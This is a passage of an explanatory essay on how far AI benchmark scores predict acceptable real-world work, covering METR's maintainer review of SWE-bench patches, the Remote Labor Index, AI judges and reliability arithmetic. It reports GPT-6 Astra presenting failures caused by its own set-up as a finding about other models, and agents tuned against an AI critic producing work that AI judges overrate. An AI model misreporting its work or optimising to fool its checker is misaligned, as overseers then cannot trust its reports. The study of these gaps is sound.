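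Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference mainly to unfamiliarity, since GitHub has at least 340 times as many Python projects as projects in any of these languages, but they acknowledge that the languages are also hard by design. Professional programmers would do badly in Whitespace too, and that wouldn't mean they couldn't program. Still, the experiment shows that a score of 100% in Python doesn't carry over to every language in which the same problem can be solved. This doesn't matter to a company that writes Python, but a company with an obscure in-house language should test models on that language.

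An experiment with invented human languages comes closer to separating ability from familiarity. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow the meaning of an instruction when it conflicts with the word patterns in their training data. They described the languages in plain English, without examples, and asked the models to write in them. They ran each of seven sets of instructions 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo 2 and Llama 3, and on Qwen3 both with and without step-by-step thinking.

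Three of the seven prompts concerned letter pairs that are rare in English. The first asked only for a story. The second listed the rare pairs but still asked for a story in ordinary English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only echoed their prompts, the second and third would have produced similar text. In GPT-4o's typical output, rare pairs made up 0% of all letter pairs after the first prompt, 0.2% after the second and 57% after the third.

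In two further prompts, models had to add a second, irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside each main verb. When the instructions required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less alike in every model. The last two tasks were translations with answer keys, and each combined about 15 or more rules on vocabulary, tense and word order. In the harder one, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On this task, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity to the key of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was sometimes exactly right. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

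Zimmerman and colleagues mainly conclude that the models can follow new rules that no surface pattern in their training data would explain. But they also compare the models' poor translations with their high benchmark scores. GPT-4, whose scores they use in place of GPT-4o's, got 86.4% on MMLU and 92.0% on GSM8K. Llama 3 got 93.0% on a test of school science. They consider two explanations. The benchmarks may test different abilities from the translation tasks, or they may not require the abilities they are supposed to measure. The researchers find the second more plausible because they think most of what people call reasoning requires following meaning.

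This goes beyond the evidence. The translation tasks require a model to do many things at once. A model that applied each of 17 rules correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get all of them right in only 17% of attempts. The researchers note that wrong output can't show whether a model misunderstood a rule or understood it but couldn't apply it. A low score on a new test also doesn't show how a model earned a high score on an old one.

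*ConlangBench* (2026) offers some evidence about how models reach their answers. It tests translation to and from 21 existing constructed languages, some with vocabularies adapted from natural languages, such as Esperanto, and others with vocabularies invented from scratch. The results suggest that models translate by drawing on words they already know from natural languages. A high score in Esperanto could therefore come largely from knowing Spanish and French. The score would still be useful to someone who wants an Esperanto letter translated, but it would mislead a researcher who took it as a measure of how well models learn new languages.

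### Why scores rise together

Even when it is unclear what a benchmark measures, its scores can help predict results on other benchmarks. Models that do well on one tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Kearns summarises earlier studies of this pattern. Burnell and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average of 0.73 across 591 models.

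Statisticians describe this pattern with a common factor, a single hidden quantity that accounts for much of the variation in all the scores. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it accounted for about 66% of the variation. Psychologists have long found a similar pattern in people, since those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others.

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts this to practical use. Epoch AI compiles it from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have taken only a minority of the tests. The index gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

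score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D). The slope (α) determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

For example, an easy benchmark might have a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% on the easy benchmark has a capability of 2. On the hard benchmark, C − D is −1, so the formula predicts a score of 27%, even if the model has not been tested on it. In the same way, researchers can use the index to compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

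A common factor helps predict scores, but it weakens the case for discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different abilities measure different things. If one number predicts most scores fairly well, labels such as "mathematics" and "reading comprehension" add less information than they seem to. The common factor also does not have to be anything like intelligence. A developer with more money can train a larger model on more data and tune it for all the popular benchmarks, which would raise its scores together regardless of what the tasks have in common.

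### Separating ability from size

Kearns tried to separate models' capabilities from their size. The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same tests on thousands of downloadable models. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). BIG-Bench Hard is a multiple-choice benchmark with tasks as different as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

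The correlation between tasks averaged 0.64. It was 0.93 between two tasks that involve recalling details from a list, but 0.11 between a sports quiz and a logic puzzle about liars. Tasks that seem alike correlated more strongly than tasks that don't, as convergent and discriminant validity require. After Kearns subtracted the effect of size, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

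Kearns's "structured capabilities model" has three steps. The first rescales the scores, because gains get harder near 100% and guessing inflates the low end. Apart from constants, the rescaled score is log((s − g)/(1 − s)), where s is the original score and g is the share of questions that guessing would get right. On a task with two options, where g is 50%, scores of 75%, 90% and 95% become 0, 1.4 and 2.2.

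The second step explains the stretched scores by a few hidden capabilities, here five:

stretched score = (weights × capabilities) + error

The weights represent how much each task depends on each capability. The error term covers anything specific to one task, such as confusing wording.

The third step lets size affect the capabilities without fully determining them:

capability = (weight × log of size) + remainder

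Two models of the same size can therefore have different capabilities.

A standard factor analysis, without the stretching or the size term, found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, which includes both, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Stretching the scores but leaving size out gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the size term doesn't account for the difference from the standard analysis. The three factors also still followed size fairly closely, so the model at best partly separates a vague general ability into distinct ones.

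The test of prediction went better. Kearns hid one of the 19 tasks and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. The weakest 80% of models on the hidden task then served to work out how it depended on those capabilities, and Kearns predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. This resembles a real forecasting problem, in which one knows how past models did and wants to know about better ones. Kearns repeated the procedure for every task and compared three methods:

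| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error (stretched scale) |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| Other scores, by an earlier method with no error term | 1.47 |
| Other scores, by Kearns's model | 1.16 |

Both methods that used other scores predicted results better than size alone on all 19 tasks. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The experiment is weak evidence for Kearns's model specifically, but good evidence that benchmark scores add information about unseen tests beyond what size provides.

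Those unseen tests were still multiple-choice tasks from the same benchmark. The models were also less varied than you would expect from their number. Ilić and Gignac, working from an earlier version of the same leaderboard, had cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. The study establishes that scores predict other scores, but not that they predict whether the insurer's claims will be handled correctly.

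### Rankings that outlast the scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He thinks they are badly flawed but have driven progress anyway. He thinks this is partly because researchers mostly use benchmarks to decide which of two methods is better, and rankings hold up much better than scores in new conditions.

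The classic evidence comes from image classification. By 2019, researchers had competed for years on the same ImageNet test pictures, and many suspected that their methods had become tailored to those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested models on new pictures, which they collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and an improvement of one point on the old test typically went with more than one point on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder and that the earlier progress was real.

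This strongly supports Hardt's position, but language models meet its conditions less well. The image classifiers were mostly trained on the same pictures, whereas language models differ in how much they have been trained on a benchmark's type of task, and this difference can reverse a ranking.

### How far the best model is from good enough

Even a perfectly reliable ranking omits the success rates the insurer needs. Suppose that models A, B and C rank in that order on every benchmark and on real claims. Their success rates on the claims might be 60%, 50% and 40%, or 99.5%, 99% and 98%. If the insurer requires 99%, it should reject all three models in the first case but could use either A or B in the second.

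A ranking gives the order of models but not the distances between them. That is enough for choosing between models, and may be enough for comparing two training methods, but deciding whether to use any model at all depends on its absolute level of performance. In the ImageNet replication, a classifier whose accuracy dropped from 76% to 64% could keep its place in the ranking even though its error rate rose by half, from 24% to 36%.

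A percentage score is an absolute measure only of performance on the benchmark's own questions. About a third of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* came with a human result for comparison. These comparisons are of limited help because an insurer, for example, doesn't judge its staff by whether they beat the average person on exam questions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't give an absolute level of capability either. Its scale has no natural zero, and GPT-5's score of 150 is a convention. The distances between models depend on the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in much the same order, but give different distances between them.

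Someone has to measure several models on the real work before an index or a score can be used to judge whether a model is ready for it. Imagine that the insurer tries three models, with index values of 140, 145 and 150, on a sample of its claims and finds success rates of 70%, 80% and 87%. If success continued to follow the same kind of curve, the insurer would need a model at about 176 to reach 99%. Success rose by 17 percentage points over the ten index points between the worst model and the best, but going from 87% to 99% would take another 26 index points. That forecast goes far beyond the data and could easily be wrong, but the insurer couldn't have made one without the trial on real claims.

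## Passing a test versus doing acceptable work

Before the insurer can run a trial on real claims, it has to decide what counts as success. Its benchmark compared the model's verdict on each claim with an answer key. In the office, a claims manager reads the model's letter to the customer and decides whether to send it, and a letter that gives the right verdict can still need rewriting.

### What automatic graders leave out

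An automatic grader can only check what its makers specified in advance, and much of what makes a letter to a customer acceptable is never specified. Experienced staff know that a refusal must cite the policy clause and explain how to appeal, so nobody repeats this in each assignment. Quality is even harder to specify. A letter may include everything it should and still be so long-winded that the customer calls to ask what it means.

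A grader that checks only the result also misses side effects. An agent working in the insurer's software could settle a claim correctly but also overwrite the customer's address or close another claim under the same name.

Benchmark designers also tend to do part of the work beforehand. An exam question about an insurance claim contains the facts needed to decide it. In the office, someone has to find the right version of the policy, notice that the repair estimate is missing and ask the garage for it. They also have to decide what the task is, since a customer who writes that the replacement car broke down may be making a new claim, complaining about the old one, or both.

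These are reasons to expect a gap between passing a test and doing acceptable work. Software is a good field for measuring this gap because software projects already have people who accept or reject other people's work.

### Code that passed the tests but not the review

Anyone can propose a change to the code of an open-source software project, and people called maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official version. They want a change to pass the project's tests, but they also want code they can read and extend for years.

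In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge the code changes that count as successes on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers took part: two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

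The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a model or a person had written each change. They didn't have the automatic checks that usually accompany a review, so METR told them that the changes had already passed a test program. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because projects normally expect contributors to supply tests.

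Reviewers disagree about code, and a strict one may reject good work. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected changes were close.

METR therefore compares each model with the human changes instead of with perfection:

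adjusted rate = share of the model's changes accepted / share of human changes accepted

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 34% / 68% = 50%, because they would accept only 68% of the changes even if all of them were sound. If half the changes are sound and the maintainers never accept an unsound one, they will accept 0.5 × 68% = 34%. If they sometimes accept unsound changes, an acceptance rate of 34% means that fewer than half the changes are sound.

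After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human changes. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the model in the example between 42% and 62% instead of at 50%. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found one where an acceptable change had failed. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that faulty tests are more common than this, in which case the real gap is somewhat smaller.

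Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change that had passed:

- **Code quality.** The change worked, but it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere.** The change fixed the problem and broke other code in the project.
- **Failure at the core task.** The change didn't properly solve the reported problem, and the tests had missed this.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passes. Maintainers accepted only a few more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though more of Opus 4's changes passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the changes, and a benchmark that records only passes and failures would miss most of that progress.

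METR also found that acceptance rose more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. If that were right, scores would increasingly overstate how much usable work the models do. But the estimate rests on five models, and it changes a great deal with the choice of data:

| Data | Shortfall in yearly improvement (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 9.6 | 5.5 |
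| Only models that led the field at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The first three estimates are all less than about twice their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. In scikit-learn the sign is reversed, meaning that acceptance rose faster than the scores. METR considers the slower improvement in acceptance only suggestive, but is confident in the gap between the level of acceptance and the level of the scores.

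The models had one attempt at each task and got no feedback. A human contributor can fix a change and resubmit it after getting comments, so the comparison with people isn't on equal terms. METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about quality. For a team that already reviews every change, the result mostly means more rounds of review. In autonomous use, nobody sends the work back, so the first attempt has to be acceptable.

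The newest model in the study came out in autumn 2025, so the 24-point gap is for models of that generation, and models have improved a lot since. But the gap exists because tests check only part of what maintainers care about, and that applies to any model.

### Putting the maintainer's judgement into the grader

Benchmark makers can narrow the gap by grading more of what reviewers look for. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one such attempt by the coding company Cognition. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects helped build the original 150 tasks, each of which took about 40 hours of work. A change passes only if it has no "blockers", which are faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it.

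According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades code using hidden tests and a rubric, or list of criteria, that the maintainers wrote. The rubric covers whether the code behaves correctly, leaves existing features working, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions. The score therefore includes unstated requirements, quality and side effects, which tests tend to miss. The agent still receives a single, ready-made issue, so FrontierCode doesn't test whether the agent can work out what needs doing.

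Cognition reports that the new benchmark has 81% fewer false positives, or unacceptable changes that pass, than SWE-Bench Pro. If SWE-Bench Pro wrongly passed 50 changes, the new benchmark would wrongly pass about ten. That is a large improvement, but the number of unacceptable changes that still pass can't be calculated from the percentage alone.

Cognition launched a new version, FrontierCode 2.0, on October 27, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in Anthropic's November announcement of the model, the best result in the company's comparison. Claude Opus 5 had already scored 99.4% on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, which relies on tests. We cannot attribute the whole gap to the stricter standard, because the tasks also differ. METR's design isolates the effect of the standard better, because METR graded the same changes in two ways.

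### Whole jobs for paying clients

A code change is a small part of a programmer's job. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests agents on complete freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark as 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Scale AI reports a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. The average is at least 25 hours, so a minority of long projects account for much of the total hours.

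Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. An agent receives the brief and the files and does the whole job alone. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

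The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the benchmark came out. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate was 15.8%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives it as 16.1%.) In numbers of projects, the progress looks like this:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
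|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

A rise from 6 projects to 38 is far too large to be chance, but better models explain only part of it. The Center for AI Safety also gave the three newest models a better working environment, with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It added a second agent that criticises each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it. The centre found that this improves results, because agents accept their own work too readily.

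In one of the other 202 failures, the client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, plus realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts and looked convincing at first sight, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the centre judged the design unprofessional. A grader who checked only for the right stone, the right metals and a full set of files might well have passed it.

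Long projects weren't harder for the agents than short ones. Some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours take a model minutes, but models can't yet transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which skilled professionals do quickly. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model will be more reliable on short jobs than on long ones.

Even a score near 100% would leave some doubt about whether a model could do a whole occupation. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to come with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A client on a freelance site has already worked out what to ask for and collected the files, whereas an employee often has to do that as well as the task itself.

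### When an AI judges the work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built a judge from a leading AI agent, which opens both deliverables in the proper applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The centre adjusted the judge's strictness until it agreed with the human evaluators on four earlier models, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%. It then ran the judge on two newer ones:

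| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted about 45 projects, while the human evaluators accepted 20. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The centre concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people in measuring how much work is acceptable.

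The judge is limited because reviewing a project takes many of the same skills as doing it. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model and look around, and today's agents are poor at operating 3D software.

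The new working environment may have added to the problem. An agent that revises its work until an AI critic approves it will tend to produce work that AI judges rate highly, even when it has faults they can't detect. The centre doesn't test this explanation, but it would explain why agreement was good on the earlier models and poor on the newer ones.

The insurer would face the same risk if it used one model to write letters and another to approve them. If it tuned the approving model to match its managers' judgments this year and switched to a stronger writing model next year, approvals could rise partly because the faults in the letters had become harder to spot.

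### Epoch AI's own office

Freelance projects come with a brief, but office work often depends on knowing how the office does things. Hong and colleagues tested models on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own office in October 2026. The tasks were in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects, and required the models to gather context and use tools. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average, but neither produced any work that Epoch would have accepted without changes.

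Some criteria are much easier to meet than others, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, the models could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning these into experiments that someone could carry out.

Work is also usually acceptable only if it meets all of a task's criteria. If a task had ten criteria and a model met each of them 65% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten in only 1.3% of attempts. To meet all ten half the time, it would need to meet each one 93% of the time. Real criteria overlap, so the true numbers would be less extreme, but a model's rubric scores can rise for a long time before much of its work becomes acceptable.

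Some of the mistakes were ones that a rubric can catch but an automatic test would probably miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, but it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Although the code ran and the report was complete, GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, when they came from its own set-up.

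In the design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still made a chart cluttered with information, while the human designer made a clean, simple one. Nobody had written down how much information was too much, so the model would have had to infer that from the examples.

Newer models were available a month later. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for Epoch's employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks.

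In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee ranks GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 166 and Fable 5.1 second with 164. The same two models did best on Epoch's office tasks in October. The index therefore helped to identify the best models, but Epoch could not have known from a score of 166 that even these models would fall short of its standard.

### Checkable and open-ended work

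Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. METR found a similar divide in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models in METR's tests usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and at optimisation, where a program can measure the result.

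METR also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Training helps explain the divide. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works well when the check is fast, accurate and inexpensive to run, as it is for a mathematical answer or code with good tests.

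Training works less well for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to judge whether the choice was good, and people may still disagree. A developer could use human reviewers, who are slow, or an AI judge, which is fast. But a model trained against an AI judge learns to satisfy that judge, and the Remote Labor Index has shown how much an AI judge's verdicts can differ from what a client would accept.

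Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It found that progress on three of the four measures it examined had sped up since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and are trained with much more reinforcement learning. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

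The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though a program can score the answers. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. There was only about a year of earlier data, so a speed-up could have gone unnoticed. Still, developers could train a model on a task that a program can check, but they may not have done so. Even if a program could check the insurer's claims, models might handle them little better as they improve at mathematics.

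The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people make too much of the divide, and that they confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. One of his examples is a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research, in which models and experts both rate over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models' ratings will be as good as an expert's in the first half of 2028.

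Law is another example: on a benchmark of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd also argues that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on less checkable tasks but take longer. In Todd's view, skills also carry over from more checkable tasks to less checkable ones.

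Todd is right that the two claims are different, and METR's results support this, since Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on the hard-to-score tasks too. But some of his evidence comes from easier kinds of open-ended work. Rating an argument is a narrower skill than coming up with a good one, and the benchmark can measure it only because experts have already supplied the ratings. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

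### How fast the gaps are narrowing

Models are quickly getting better at producing acceptable work, though from a low starting point. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months, reaching 15.8% with Fable 5. Stronger models have come out since, so the best rate is probably higher now. Hong and colleagues at Epoch mention a researcher who had earlier tried to hand his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. Epoch has since automated part of its chart-making.

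If the automation rate follows the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch's index assumes for benchmark scores, and progress continues at the pace of those eight months, the best rate would pass 50% in early 2027 and 90% around October 2027. This is a rough estimate based on only two measurements. Progress may also be slower, because part of the rise came from the one-time switch to a better working environment and the last projects may be the hardest.

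Models can improve quickly at real work without narrowing the gap between benchmark results and work performance, because benchmark results are improving too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own models on internal research work. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The forecast lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI, task length also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

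Some of that difference may come from the forecasts rather than the benchmarks, because the forecasts estimate task lengths indirectly from scores on Epoch's index. But METR's maintainer study, which used no forecasts, found a difference in the same direction. When success meant passing the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. That figure fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work.

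## Average success versus dependable operation

METR's figures of 50 minutes and 8 minutes both describe tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. An insurer that wants to stop checking the claims a model handles needs a much higher success rate. It also needs to know which claims the model gets wrong and whether it gets the same ones wrong every time, which an average doesn't show.

### Two ways to succeed 90% of the time

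Two models could each settle 90% of the insurer's claims correctly but fail in different ways. The first fails at random, with a 10% chance of error on every claim. The second always fails on the same 10% of claims, perhaps those about leased cars, and always settles the rest correctly.

Running each claim several times separates the two. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

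chance that at least one of k runs succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance that all k runs succeed = pᵏ

With eight runs per claim, the results look like this:

| Model | Average success | At least one of 8 runs succeeds | All 8 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at random | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Always fails on the same tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first model would work almost perfectly for a programmer whose tests catch every bad attempt. The insurer, which can't easily spot a wrongly refused claim, would do better with the second model. Once its staff learn that this model can't handle leased cars, they can send those claims to a person and rely on the model for the rest. They couldn't do this with the first model because they wouldn't know which claims to send.

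If a model averages 90%, the share of claims it gets right in all eight runs can range from 43% to 90%. Real models fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, GPT-5 averaged 50% and would succeed in all eight runs on about 33% of the tasks, compared with 0.4% for a model with a 50% chance on every task.

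METR runs each task only six times, so "every time" means six out of six. A model with a 90% chance of succeeding at a task would still succeed in all six runs 53% of the time.

Sorting results by type of work can show where failures concentrate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring the training of new models but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

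### How errors add up over a long task

The same arithmetic applies within a single task. Suppose settling a claim takes 20 steps, such as finding the policy, reading the repair estimate and checking the excess, and an error at any step spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time settles 36% of claims correctly (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. To settle 99% of claims correctly, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

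People make mistakes at this sort of rate too, but they notice many of them and go back. If e is the error rate per step, r the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs, and n the number of steps, then

success = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes errors on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%. Making errors on only 1% of steps in the first place would have the same effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced its time horizon, attributes the growing length of tasks models can do mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

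These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors often cluster in the harder tasks. Suppose nine claims in ten are simple, with 99% success per step, and the tenth is hard, with 59% per step. The average per step is still 95%, but the agent now finishes 74% of claims correctly instead of 36%, because most of the errors fall on the same few claims. Multiplying average step rates can therefore make an agent look much less reliable than it is.

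Dependence between errors can also make an agent less reliable. An agent that misreads a clause in the policy will probably misread it again when it checks its own work, so its repair rate for that error is close to zero, even if it is good at catching typing mistakes. The same misreading will affect every other claim under that clause. An insurer whose staff make a thousand errors a year sees them a few at a time, from different people, while a single model could make all thousand in the week after a change of wording.

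### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. It measures difficulty, and METR warns that it is not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security to do the tasks, and takes a type of average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the agent on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for its index, to the results:

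chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizons have grown enormously. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, who works at METR:

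| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The doubling time over the whole period from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

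The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR had few tasks hard enough for the newer models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but she still concluded that she had underestimated how fast the models were improving.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift every model's horizon together, so the growth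 rate would not change.

### From 50% to 80%, and on to 99%

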